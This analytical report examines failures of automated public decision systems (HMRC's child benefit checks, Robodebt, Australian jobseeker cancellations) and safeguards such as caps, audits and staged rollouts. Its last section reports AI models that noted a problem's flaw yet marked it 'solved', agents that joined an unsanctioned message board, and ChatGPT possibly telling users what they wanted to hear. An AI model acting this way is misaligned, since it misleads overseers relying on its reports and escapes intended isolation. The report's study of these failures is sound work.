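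The count of eligible claimants also rose over time. HMRC's evaluation found only 933, which made it seem that nearly three-quarters of the group were claiming wrongly, according to Parallel Parliament's *Child Benefit*. The later count was 1,411. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants overturned around 14 per cent of the pilot's findings of ineligibility on appeal. Those successful appeals would account for most of the increase.

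Based on interim results, HMRC secured money for the rollout in the autumn 2024 budget while the pilot was still running.

### Three changes before the rollout

The process that HMRC launched in August 2025 differed from the one it had tested. HMRC had planned to use staff with compliance experience from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they were not available in time, so it used temporary staff. Reading a payroll record takes some judgement because a payment may be a pension from a former job or come from an employer abroad. HMRC thought this was too complicated for the new staff at the start, so it moved the payroll check to the end of the enquiry, after claimants' payments had stopped.

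HM Treasury's *Child Benefit* (2025), a written answer to Parliament that November, explained the change as a way to "streamline the process" and did not mention the staff shortage. The change removed a human bottleneck, because the number of enquiries no longer depended on how many payroll records experienced staff could check. It was not auto-adjudication, since HMRC says that staff still suspended every payment by hand.

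HMRC also sent a longer form to everyone who had travelled to a country in the European Economic Area. The pilot's form had 14 questions on five pages, while the new one had 73 questions on 14 pages and asked for documents such as payslips, birth certificates and a doctor's letter. Some of these additions were reasonable, because the pilot had shown that HMRC needed more information to identify people who keep their child benefit after moving to Europe under Britain's withdrawal agreement with the EU. But HMRC did not test the form or consult its own customer service specialists, and it sent the form to people who had only been on holiday.

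The third change was an accident. The pilot had looked for absences in the previous 12 months, but the data for the rollout went back five years. HMRC did not notice until after the rollout had begun, because the Home Office was matching about the same share of claimants as before.

Staff agreed on the first two changes at a workshop in May 2025. No single senior official was responsible for the scheme, and nobody formally assessed how the changes might affect claimants. The law under which HMRC obtained the travel data requires a pilot, and a cross-government board reviews the results. HMRC did not tell the board about the changes before the board gave final approval that July. The board's remit covered data sharing but not how HMRC treated people afterwards. HMRC could therefore meet the legal requirement with a pilot of a process it had already decided to change.

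### How a missing return flight looked like emigration

The method treated a flight out of the UK with no recorded return as a sign that the person had stayed abroad. But airlines send passenger details before departure, so the records show who planned to travel. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* mentions a woman who lost her payments over a flight she didn't board because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate.

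People who flew out and came back another way were also at risk, because neither the pilot nor the rollout used ferry or Channel Tunnel records. One family flew from London to France at Easter, returned by ferry and received a letter.

All three of HMRC's changes affected Simon Pilbrow, whose case The Detail reported in *HMRC ‘urgently reviewing’ flawed benefit crackdown as families impacted across the UK*. He spent five days in Vienna in 2023, flying both ways through Heathrow. In October 2025 HMRC wrote that it had no record of his return. The pilot's checks would not have gone back that far. A payroll check would have shown that he worked at Tesco. He got the long form because Austria is in the EEA. In other cases HMRC questioned claims for children who were born after the supposed absence.

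The problem was worst in Northern Ireland, where many people use Dublin airport and there are no passport checks at the land border. Someone who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through Dublin left no record of returning. HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a September letter that 744 of the 826 Northern Irish claimants in the rollout (90 per cent) were eligible.

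The pilot contained enough Northern Irish cases to reveal this, although Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, had suggested that it might have contained too few. He put the number at about 140, according to the Treasury Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026). The Detail's *HMRC rolled out anti-fraud system despite pilot showing almost 80% error rate* found that the pilot had flagged 129 families in Northern Ireland and that only 28 of them had left. In the pilot as a whole, 46 per cent of the people investigated were eligible or still on a British payroll. At that rate, about 60 of the 129 families would have been flagged wrongly, with a standard error of about six. The actual number was 101, roughly seven standard errors higher. A gap that large would almost never occur by chance, and HMRC could have seen it by breaking the results down by region.

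### Comparing the pilot with the rollout

By October 2025 HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped the payments in all of them. The National Audit Office compared the outcomes as they stood in April 2026.

| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| People investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Cleared by a payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
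| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Not yet decided | 0 | 628 (3%) |

The pilot's 61 per cent is the ineligible share of the enquiries HMRC opened after removing 527 people on a British payroll. The rollout's enquiries included such people, which made its ineligible share look lower. To make the two comparable, the National Audit Office added the 527 back to the pilot, which lowers its figure to 54 per cent. If payroll cases are excluded from both instead, the figures are 61 per cent for the pilot and 49 per cent for the rollout.

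The ineligible share fell on either basis, so the timing of the payroll check can't be the main reason. Chance can't be the main reason either, because the pilot's standard error was less than one percentage point. HMRC attributes the fall to its decision, once problems emerged, to let people confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents. It also used a simpler payroll check that favoured the claimant. Both could have let some ineligible people through. The five-year period is another plausible cause, because a return record is more likely to be missing when someone has made more trips. The published totals do not separate these effects.

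If HMRC had done the check first, about 5,300 fewer families would have lost money. The National Audit Office's summary appears to leave out these families when it reports that over 8,000 eligible claimants had their payments suspended. Marks's figures for 27 July 2026 include them, and show about 14,400 eligible families, 9,300 ineligible families and 100 undecided cases.

### The harm that the pilot had measured

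Roughly 9,000 eligible families would therefore have lost payments even with the payroll check in place. The pilot gave good reason to expect this, because 39 per cent of its enquiries had stopped payments to someone eligible. HMRC planned to find 20,475 ineligible claims in the first year. At the pilot's final rates, it would have had to open about 33,000 enquiries to do so, and would have stopped payments to almost 13,000 eligible families. Even the earlier count of 933 implied that about 7,000 eligible families would lose payments.

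HMRC knew that it would catch some eligible people, but expected them to make up less than 1 per cent of all recipients and to face a "small additional administrational burden". One per cent of 6.9 million families is 69,000. It would have been more useful to measure how many of the people whose payments HMRC stopped were eligible, as a share of that group. In another assessment before the rollout, HMRC had called the risk of such errors "remote" and "tolerable", according to The Detail's *HMRC deemed risk ‘remote’ before wrongly cutting child benefit for thousands*.

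HMRC also took the pilot's 61 per cent as support for stopping payments before claimants could reply. It could have protected most of the eligible families cheaply by giving a month's notice. A month of child benefit for one child is about £117, so giving notice to all 9,300 ineligible claimants would have cost roughly £1.1 million, or perhaps £2 million allowing for larger families. HMRC estimates that the rollout saved £60 million.

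### The correction and the restart

HMRC opened 200 to 400 enquiries a week until mid-September, about 2,000 in all. This slow start could have served as a second pilot, this time of the real process. But claimants had a month to reply, and HMRC had no direct measure of how the checks were affecting them. HMRC then expanded the checks quickly.

In *Child Benefit*, Treasury minister Tomlinson (2026) told Parliament that HMRC had noticed the problem in mid-October and informed ministers later that month. By then, growing numbers of claimants were calling, and MPs and journalists were raising cases. Yet HMRC opened its highest weekly number of enquiries, 5,240, in the week beginning 20 October, after it had noticed the problem.

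HMRC decided on 29 October to bring back the payroll check, and stopped opening new enquiries at about the same time. By mid-November it had checked all the existing cases and automatically restored 5,327 families' payments, with arrears. It let others confirm their eligibility by telephone, apologised, and gave people four more weeks to send evidence. The National Audit Office credits HMRC with making these changes within two to four weeks of the problems emerging, much faster than the response to Robodebt or MiDAS. Individual families could wait longer for their cases to be resolved. HMRC had finished 76 per cent of the eligible cases by mid-November and 93 per cent by the end of December, but could not work out how long the average family went without money. By April 2026 it had paid 51 people a total of £3,200 in compensation.

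The early results were misleading. At the end of December, only 8 per cent of the cases HMRC had closed were ineligible, but by the end of February the share was 41 per cent. Eligible families tend to reply quickly, while HMRC waits until after the deadline to close the cases of people who don't reply. In the pilot, later appeals had lowered this share. A pilot's result is therefore reliable only once nearly all the cases and appeals have finished.

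The £60 million in savings was less than half of the £128 million HMRC had expected from the first year, partly because HMRC completed fewer enquiries than planned. The savings average about £6,300 per ineligible claim, or more than four years of payments for one child. The estimate must therefore include payments already made, payments HMRC assumes would have continued for years, or both.

HMRC restarted in March 2026 with a cap of 50 new enquiries a week and raised it to 100 in the second half of April. Claimants now get at least a month to respond before HMRC stops their payments. HMRC again does the payroll check first, the form is shorter, and the travel data now cover ferries and the Channel Tunnel. HMRC leaves out Northern Irish claimants who travelled to Ireland. At first, a separate team also reviewed how every case was handled.

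Marks reported that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July, more than twice as many as those two caps would have allowed. It has since made the checks part of its normal work. Only about 650 of the new cases had closed by 27 July, and almost half of those were ineligible. HMRC had expanded again before it knew the outcome of five cases in six. The risk to families is smaller this time, because those who reply promptly keep their payments.

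### Robodebt's trials

Australia's Department of Human Services also ran trials before Robodebt, and it learned even less from them. Only about 40 per cent of the people contacted in its 2015 pilots responded, according to the Royal Commission's overview in Tasmanian Times, so the department could expect to calculate most debts without hearing from the person.

The department never properly evaluated the pilots or the manual version that followed. In July 2016 it began a limited release of the online system to about 1,000 people, and by September it was sending 20,000 notices a week. It still had faults to fix and had put off testing the screens with users until 2017.

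Two months was too short to learn much from complaints. Under the assumptions of the earlier complaint model, 1,000 people would have made about 15 complaints, most of them after the full launch.

The department could have learned much more by having officers get payroll records from employers for a few hundred people and comparing the results with the averaged debts. That would have shown how often averaging was wrong and by how much. The department would still not have known whether averaging was lawful, because a pilot can't establish whether an agency has the legal power to apply a rule.

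### What a valid pilot needs

A pilot's results apply to a rollout only if both use the same process, staff and data, and cover the same kinds of people. If experienced officers run the pilot and temporary staff run the scheme, the pilot partly measures the officers' judgement. An agency that expects to rely on temporary staff should use them in the pilot too.

HMRC was right to choose its 200,000 claimants at random, because a random sample resembles the whole caseload. But such a sample contains few people from small groups, so an agency should add cases from any group for which it knows the data are weak. HMRC, for example, knew that travel records had gaps around Northern Ireland. Someone also has to read the unusual files. A fault that affects one case in 1,000 has about a 97 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 3,656 enquiries, but three or four odd cases will not change an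 overall percentage enough for anyone to notice.

The agency also needs to record how many people it wrongly affects, how long they go without money and what they have to do to put things right. It should follow up a sample of people who don't reply to its letters, because otherwise a confusing letter can make the scheme look more accurate. HMRC tracked ineligible claims and losses prevented. Those figures are useful, but they would not have shown that the long form was causing trouble.

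One named official should then decide whether to expand the scheme, using limits set before the results come in. For example, HMRC could have decided in advance not to expand if more than one in ten of the families whose payments it stopped were eligible. The official should make this decision before the government budgets for the savings.

Any change to the process should lead to a new test. While the test runs, the agency keeps paying people who have moved abroad. HMRC originally put those losses at £10 million to £30 million a year, so a month's delay would have cost about £0.8 million to £2.5 million. That is modest for a programme meant to save £366 million over five years.

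The new test could also have been small. About 39 per cent of the people whose payments HMRC stopped in the pilot were eligible, compared with about 60 per cent in the rollout. HMRC opened 219 cases in the rollout's first week, and a sample of that size has a standard error of only about three percentage points. If that week was typical, HMRC could have detected the change by waiting for those results before opening thousands more cases.

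HMRC may soon have to decide whether to test another change. Marks expects the long-term savings to fall short of the original estimate, and HMRC proposes to make up some of the difference by extending the period in which it looks for absences. It plans safeguards, including one for people whose absence came before their claim. But older trips also contributed to the problems in 2025, and the results from the restarted checks can't show how accurate the method would be over a longer period.

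## Which limits stop one error from reaching everyone?

When HMRC restarted its child benefit checks in March 2026, it opened no more than 50 new enquiries a week. A cap like this limits the blast radius, the largest number of people one error can affect before someone stops it. It also protects people from faults nobody has thought to test for.

### Caps

The blast radius is at most the weekly cap multiplied by the number of weeks before the system stops. With a detection lag of eight weeks, a cap of 50 people a week exposes up to 400 people to a faulty rule, while 20,000 cases a week exposes up to 160,000. The number harmed may be lower because the rule may treat some of those people correctly.

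Agencies seldom pause a system as soon as they learn of a problem. An Australian department recently took almost ten months to pause one after lawyers questioned it, so the last column adds a 43-week delay.

| Cases a week | People exposed if the system stops after 8 weeks | People exposed after 43 more weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 400 | 2,550 |
| 1,000 | 8,000 | 51,000 |
| 20,000 | 160,000 | 1,020,000 |

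A cap therefore protects people when officials ignore warnings as well as when complaints are slow. It would have mattered a great deal in Robodebt, because more than half the people affected got their debts after the warning had reached the prime minister.

A low cap causes long delays. At 50 cases a week, Robodebt would have taken more than 330 years to review the discrepancies it first targeted. An agency can instead raise the cap in steps, keeping each level for as long as it takes to detect an error. If it spent eight weeks each at 50, 500 and 5,000 cases a week, it could move to 20,000 a week after 24 weeks. It would have exposed 44,400 people by then, but a common fault should have come to light among the first 400.

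### Sampled audits

In a sampled audit, a person fully checks randomly chosen decisions, whether or not anyone has complained. This can shorten the detection lag, because the auditor doesn't have to wait for people to notice a mistake and object. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, the Law Council of Australia asked a Senate inquiry for random human audits of automated decisions, particularly to protect people who can't easily get legal help.

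Suppose an auditor checks 100 random decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 3 per cent, the chance of this result would be 0.97 to the power of 100, or just under 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3 per cent. When no errors are found, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of decisions checked, so checking 300 would lower it to about 1 per cent.

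Checking 100 files is about as informative for two million decisions as for 20,000. If each staff review costs A$400, as in the earlier example, checking 100 files a week would add A$2 to the cost of each letter when 20,000 are sent weekly.

A check of ten random files would expose an error rate like that of MiDAS. The computer's findings were wrong 85 per cent of the time, so ten files would have contained eight or nine bad ones on average, and the chance of finding none was about one in 170 million. Rare faults are much harder to catch. If a fault affects one case in 1,000, an auditor who checks 100 files has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it.

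The auditor can use sequential checking, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, instead of fixing the number of files in advance. After each file, the auditor weighs the evidence so far and stops once it is strong enough to decide either way.

Suppose the agency can tolerate an error rate of 2 per cent but not one of 20 per cent. A wrong decision is ten times as likely under the higher rate, and a correct one is about 0.82 times as likely (80 divided by 98). The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 10 for each wrong decision and by 0.82 for each correct one. The auditor halts the system if the score reaches 19 and clears it if the score falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chances of wrongly halting and wrongly clearing the system to roughly 5 per cent each. Two wrong decisions in the first ten files are enough to halt the system, and 15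 correct ones in a row are enough to clear it. At MiDAS's error rate, the auditor would have halted the system within three files about 94 per cent of the time.

The limits have to account for repeated looks at the data. Someone who runs an ordinary significance test after every file and stops at the first alarming result will wrongly conclude that many sound systems are faulty.

Auditing a large sample of decisions won't reveal errors in the system's evidence if the auditor relies on the same evidence. An auditor of Robodebt would have had to check people's pay with their employers, not just recalculate the income averages. An auditor also has to compare the system's rules with the statute, because every decision can follow those rules and still be unlawful.

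### Circuit breakers and Knight Capital

An audit offers no protection if managers can ignore it. A circuit breaker is a rule, set in advance, that halts a system when a measured warning sign passes a threshold. In the US stock market, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent, except near the end of the day. A 20 per cent fall ends trading for the day. Because the measure, the thresholds and the conditions for restarting are already set, nobody has to argue about them during a crash.

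A circuit breaker only works if it measures the right thing. On 1 August 2012, a software fault cost the American trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million and pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). The overall market index barely moved that day, so a breaker based on it could not have helped.

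Knight Capital's software could not detect when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more. UNSW's *SEC charges Knight Capital with violations of market access rule* records that the software sent more than 4 million orders in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. That is about 19,000 orders for each customer order, or almost 1,500 a second.

Knight had a tool for monitoring its risk but had not connected it to the software that placed orders. Quimbee's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* explains that trading therefore continued after Knight passed its capital limits. The system had also sent staff emails that could have revealed the problem before the market opened, but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and nobody reviewed them in time. Knight kept sending orders while its technicians looked for the cause.

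A breaker could have compared the number of orders sent with the number customers had placed. Trading firms split large orders into many small ones, so a ratio well above 1 to 1 is normal. But even if the limit had been 100 to 1 and all 212 customer orders had arrived at once, Knight would have reached it after 21,200 orders, or about 14 seconds at its average rate.

The US market regulator, the SEC (2013), found that Knight had also not properly reviewed whether its controls worked. Knight agreed to pay $12 million in the first case under a rule requiring firms with direct market access to control such risks.

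For a benefits agency, the best measure is probably the error rate among randomly audited decisions, because too many of the people harmed never complain. Whoever can restart the system should not be responsible for delivering its savings, and should have to record what went wrong and how the agency fixed it.

### Australia's jobseeker cancellations

Australia recently paused and partly restarted an automated system without such a rule. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) oversees a scheme that penalises people on unemployment benefits who repeatedly miss appointments or other compulsory activities. Services Australia decides whether they had a reasonable excuse. Until April 2022, the law required the agency to reduce or cancel their payment if they didn't have one. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so an official also had to consider whether the penalty was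 appropriate in the person's circumstances.

Nobody changed the software to reflect the new law, so the computer still cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded that there was no reasonable excuse (Commonwealth Ombudsman, *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, 2025). Although a person took part in each case, nobody made the decision that the law required.

The fault caused 985 unlawful cancellations affecting 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those affected, compared with 16 per cent of people using the employment service. The system made only eight or nine of these cancellations a week, far fewer than HMRC's cap would have allowed, but the total grew because the fault lasted 27 months. Even a low cap therefore needs an audit alongside it.

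Services Australia checked the quality of its decisions, including whether legislation supported them. But its staff assumed that automatic cancellation was lawful, so the checks were unlikely to reveal the problem. Outside lawyers raised the problem in September 2023 while advising DEWR on another matter. DEWR received draft legal advice in March 2024 and paused the cancellations on 4 July.

The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations after the lawyers' warning in September, but concluded that DEWR knew enough to act after the draft advice in March. If cancellations continued at a steady rate, roughly 350 came after the warning and about 130 after the draft advice. A rule requiring a pause whenever lawyers seriously doubt that a penalty is lawful would have prevented many of these.

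The pause was incomplete, and the system wrongly cancelled another 45 people's payments automatically under a separate power. As at Knight, deciding to stop was not enough without a reliable way to stop the software. DEWR also made no public announcement at the time and did not brief the Ombudsman's office until late November.

DEWR's secretary decides when each power returns. In August 2026, Duggan promised in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* to resume them only once satisfied that the decisions and software would work as intended and comply with the law. On 26 October, DEWR resumed cancelling payments to people who do not get back in touch with employment services within four weeks, and suspending payments to people who refuse suitable work. It expects the remaining powers to return in early 2027. The government has promised to involve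 humans in key decisions and to use discretion properly where the law requires it.

This restart is staged by type of decision, and Duggan's statement sets no weekly limit. The Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports in *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations* that, before the pause, more than 80,000 payments were being cancelled in a year under the rules that have returned. At that rate, about 1,500 a week, a new fault that took eight weeks to detect could affect more than 12,000 people. Economic Justice Australia, an advocacy group that opposes the restart, estimates that the scheme had unlawfully cancelled the payments of roughly 310,000 people. DEWR is still identifying people who may be owed compensation.

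### Canary release and the CrowdStrike failure

Software companies often begin a staged rollout with a canary release. Engineers install the new version on a small share of machines, compare them with machines still running the old version, and extend it to more machines only if it causes no extra failures.

On 19 July 2024 CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a faulty update to its Windows customers without first trying it on a small share of their machines. Computers crashed around the world, disrupting airlines, hospitals and banks. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had affected 8.5 million devices. Technicians had to fix many of them by hand, because withdrawing the update did not repair computers that could no longer start. If CrowdStrike had first sent the update to a random 1 per cent of those devices and waited, about 85,000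 would have crashed.

CrowdStrike had tested the update. According to the company's analysis, its automated checker was built on the assumption that the software would supply 21 pieces of data. The software supplied only 20, and trying to read the missing one crashed Windows. Like Services Australia's quality checks, the checker relied on the same mistaken assumption as the work it was checking. A canary release could have exposed the fault even if nobody had questioned that assumption, because it would have run the update on real machines.

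Before the failure, CrowdStrike let customers delay new versions of its main software, but it sent smaller updates to everyone at once. It did this because the smaller updates help detect new attacks, and a customer who waits for one may be attacked in the meantime. After the failure, it began releasing these updates in stages too.

A benefits agency can use the same method, but it has to wait longer between stages because a wrong debt may take weeks to be discovered, whereas a crashed computer is obvious within minutes. The agency should also introduce repairs in stages. DEWR's 2023 fixes for two faults in the jobseeker system created another, which led to 99 wrong penalties for 73 people before the department corrected it.

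### Reversible first steps

An agency can also reduce the harm each error does by starting with a step that is easy to undo. It might ask for an explanation before stopping a payment, and wait until a dispute is resolved before collecting a debt.

When an employment provider reported that someone at the strictest stage of the jobseeker scheme had missed an activity, the system suspended their payment immediately, although people at earlier stages had five business days to respond. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 of these reports and rejected 27 per cent, or about 4,900, after talking to the jobseeker, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025). Many of these jobseekers had been ill or had confused the date, time or place. The Ombudsman recommended that everyone ideally get five days before a suspension.

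Officials can restore a suspended payment fairly easily, but a person whose payment is cancelled loses four weeks' income and has to apply again. By December 2025 DEWR had arranged repayments to 604 of the 964 people, averaging about A$1,445 each. The Ombudsman still considered DEWR's approach unfair, partly because people had to find old records to claim for other losses. A repayment more than a year later also can't undo an eviction for unpaid rent.

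Notifying people does little good if the agency then treats silence as grounds for a debt or a penalty, as happened under Robodebt and MiDAS. Before imposing either, an agency could try another way of reaching the person or look for the missing evidence itself.

A rule against collecting disputed debts, like the one the Royal Commission proposed, would have let Grant Bauserman keep his tax refund while Michigan's agency considered his protest.

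### What the law requires

Several governments now regulate automated decisions, but none of the rules below sets a maximum number of decisions a week.

| Rule | Main protection | Effect on volume |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan's 2017 statute | An employee must examine the facts before the agency finds fraud | Indirect, because this takes staff time |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | Testing and monitoring, with a human making the final decision in the two highest-impact categories | Indirect, in those two categories |
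| US federal guidance on high-impact AI (2025) | Testing, monitoring, human oversight and a route to appeal | Agencies must stop using systems that don't comply, unless they get a waiver |
| EU AI Act | Trained staff who can override or stop a high-risk system | The user must suspend a system that may pose a serious risk |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A right to contest a fully automated decision and obtain human intervention | None |
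| Australia's Digital Protections Framework | Still a draft | None yet |

Michigan's law is the most direct response to an earlier failure. It bars the agency from finding fraud solely because a computer has spotted a discrepancy, and requires an employee to conclude independently that the person acted intentionally. If employees actually make that judgment themselves, their time again limits the number of fraud findings.

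The British law does less to contain a mass error, because it depends on each person objecting. In the earlier complaint model, only 5 per cent of those affected objected. The Act also lets organisations make fully automated decisions more freely than before, though it sets stricter limits for sensitive information such as health records.

The European and American definitions of AI generally exclude software that only follows rules written by people, so these regulations probably would not cover a simple averaging program like Robodebt's. The American guidance also binds only federal agencies, so it would not cover MiDAS, which belonged to a state.

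The EU's requirements for high-risk AI systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. These systems include AI that authorities use to grant, cut or reclaim essential benefits. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements, until December 2027 at the latest for benefit systems. The GDPR, a separate European law, already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*.

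The 2022 Australian law that changed "must" to "may" also required DEWR's secretary to issue a framework of rules on natural justice, human rights, transparency, privacy and accessibility in digital employment services. DEWR drafted the rules, then deferred them after the Robodebt inquiry so that they would match wider reforms to automated decision-making. The Ombudsman thought it would have been better to issue rules and revise them later. DEWR consulted on a new draft in September 2026 and restarted the two jobseeker penalties the next month, when the rules were still not final.

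### Costs and ways around the limits

Limits can delay money that people need. If a breaker halted all processing, new claimants would go unpaid because of a fault in the debt system. The agency can avoid this by limiting only debts, penalties and stopped payments. The breaker also should not trip too easily. In January 2016 China introduced a market breaker that paused trading after a 5 per cent fall and closed the market after 7 per cent. It closed the market twice in its first four trading days, and regulators then suspended it. Critics argued that the narrow gap between the two thresholds had encouraged investors to rush to sell before the market closed.

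Another objection is that fraud will continue while an agency waits. Suppose it receives 1,000 cases a week in which someone is wrongly getting A$300 a week, and waits eight weeks to act on each. Each week's cases then cost it an extra A$2.4 million, some of which it may never recover. This objection is strong against a permanently low cap, but weaker against a short trial or a few days' notice. The agency can also exempt cases with strong individual evidence of fraud.

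Requiring human approval may achieve little if reviewers approve everything, as Cigna's 1.2-second sign-offs suggest. An agency can test its reviewers by adding cases it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. It can also set a minimum time per case, which limits how many cases can be approved. At 20 minutes per case, 100 officers each working 35 hours a week could approve at most 10,500 cases a week.

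Operators can also choose thresholds they will never reach. A breaker that allows half of all penalties to be wrong would be nearly useless, and so would one that counts errors as a share of everyone on the benefit, as HMRC's forecast did. Publishing the measure and threshold before launch would make this easier to spot. The Royal Commission also recommended that the government consider creating or expanding a body with power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The government agreed to consider it, which is much weaker than giving an outsider the power to stop a system.

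## Would capable AI inside one institution repeat the pattern?

Four conditions together made Robodebt and MiDAS so harmful. The agencies applied one flawed assumption to everyone, decided cases quickly, took a long time to discover or admit their mistakes, and ruled against people who didn't respond. An agency could now give the same work to a language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, which can read documents, write letters and follow instructions in ordinary English. Using a language model would change some of these conditions much more than others.

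### Would the model question a bad rule?

Robodebt's software could only follow its code. Asking when the job ended would have resolved the earlier example of a false A$5,850 debt, but the program had no step for asking. A capable model could ask, read a photograph of a payslip or write to the employer. It could also review its results and report that thousands of people on unemployment benefits had supposedly earned the same amount in every fortnight of the year.

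This is a good reason to doubt that the old failures would recur in the same form, but it holds only if the agency lets the model make enquiries and the model objects when its instructions are wrong.

The best evidence on whether models object comes from engineering rather than benefits. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it*, gave 14 models 30 pairs of mechanics problems. Each pair had one valid problem and one made impossible by changing a single value or assumption. In one impossible problem, the data implied that the left end of a beam would lift by 3.49 mm, but a gauge reading in the problem put it 2.84 mm lower. The prompts did not warn that a problem might be flawed, and the models had to mark each answer "solved" or "cannot solve".

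Three models rejected all 30 impossible problems, while the weakest rejected two. Models that were better at mechanics were not always better at spotting flaws. Opus 4.8 solved more of the 25 separate valid problems than GPT-5.5 (19 versus 16) but rejected far fewer of the impossible ones (7 versus 28).

The most worrying result for an agency comes from three recent models, which together failed to reject 12 of 90 impossible problems. All 12 answers stated the flaw, but in 11 of them the model then solved a corrected version and reported the original as solved. A program that reads only the status would miss the correction, which an engineer reading the whole answer would see. A model working on benefits might likewise write that an annual total does not show when someone was paid, but still enter a debt because the form has a field for one, and the payment system would read only the debt.

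Yang and Wang later retested four models made by Anthropic, an American AI company. In one version of the form, they replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason.

| Model | Impossible problems rejected, original form | Impossible problems rejected, "flawed" form | Valid problems solved, original form | Valid problems solved, "flawed" form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
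| Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

The outcome therefore depends a lot on whether the agency's form has a place for an objection. However, three of the four models solved fewer valid problems with the new form.

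Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 impossible problems in three earlier runs, but only 12 in the retest, which began about a day after the first round of testing. The prompts and the reported model version were the same. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the company had changed the model or the model's answers vary a lot. Either way, an agency that tested a model once before launch could rely on a safeguard that had since weakened.

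An unlawful rule may also be harder to catch than an impossible beam. The gauge reading contradicted the other numbers in the same problem, but averaging is arithmetically sound and conflicts only with the statute and with how people actually work. A model told that averaging is department policy might have less reason to object.

Even a model that rarely objects could give an early warning, because it handles so many cases. If it objected to averaging in 1 per cent of 20,000 cases a week, managers would have 200 written objections in the first week, before any recipient had received a debt. But Robodebt's managers had heard doubts from their own lawyers before the launch and went ahead anyway, so the objections would have to go to someone willing and able to stop the scheme.

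### Many copies with the same instructions

When 100 officers receive a bad instruction, some will misunderstand it, resist it or quietly ignore it, as Michigan's examiners resisted the fraud penalty. If an agency instead runs many copies of one model, the copies have the same training and instructions, so they are likely to respond to a bad instruction in much the same way.

In the engineering test, such mistakes clustered in one type of problem. The test covered five types, with six pairs of problems for each. Together, the three recent models failed to reject 8 of 18 impossible problems about a beam resting on a bed that can push but not pull, but only 4 of 72 impossible problems of the other types. A model can look reliable on average and still do badly on one kind of case, which may be the kind an agency handles most.

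METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that roughly 1,200 AI agents meant to work in isolation had joined the same unsanctioned message board. This shows that many copies can converge on the same unwanted conduct, although OpenAI had launched several models and the agents influenced one another.

### The US humanities grants

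Bovens and Zouridis limited their theory of automated bureaucracy to routine decisions under if-then rules. Language models can also process work that calls for judgement, so they can remove human bottlenecks that older software left in place. This happened in the United States in 2025, when the government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship.

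Judge McMahon's ruling in the resulting lawsuits, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), describes the process in detail from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. Outside experts, agency staff and an advisory council normally assessed each proposal before the NEH's head decided. The agency rarely took a grant back, and one senior official could recall only "a couple" of terminations in about two decades.

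In early 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to end funding for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and several related subjects. NEH staff rated each grant's involvement in these subjects as low, medium, high or "N/A". Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, both in their twenties, then took over the review. They were from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new cost-cutting body. To find more grants to cancel among those marked "N/A", Fox gave ChatGPT a short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" Fox told it to start its answer with yes or no and use fewer than 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and neither man read the grant applications.

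The flawed assumption was that a yes to this question justified cancelling a grant. ChatGPT answered yes for a project to digitise old books with movable flaps, and for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes. McMahon suggested that it might have inferred what its users wanted to hear. That is possible, but the question itself was probably much of the problem, because almost any humanities project relates in some way to culture or identity. The answer about plastics was wrong even on that broad reading.

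Fox and Cavanaugh first met the NEH's leaders on 12 March, and the termination notices went out between 1 and 3 April. Only about 40 grants from the previous administration survived. Cavanaugh testified that DOGE worked fast so that government employees could not delay cancellations by "dragging their feet".

The case gives mixed evidence on whether fluent reasons hide mistakes. Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, did not know that ChatGPT had written the reasons, but he could see that some of them did not support cancellation. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare those grants, and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. The written reasons had made the errors easier for an expert to spot, but the notice gave the researchers who lost their money only general grounds, such as the agency's new priorities, so they could not spot the errors themselves.

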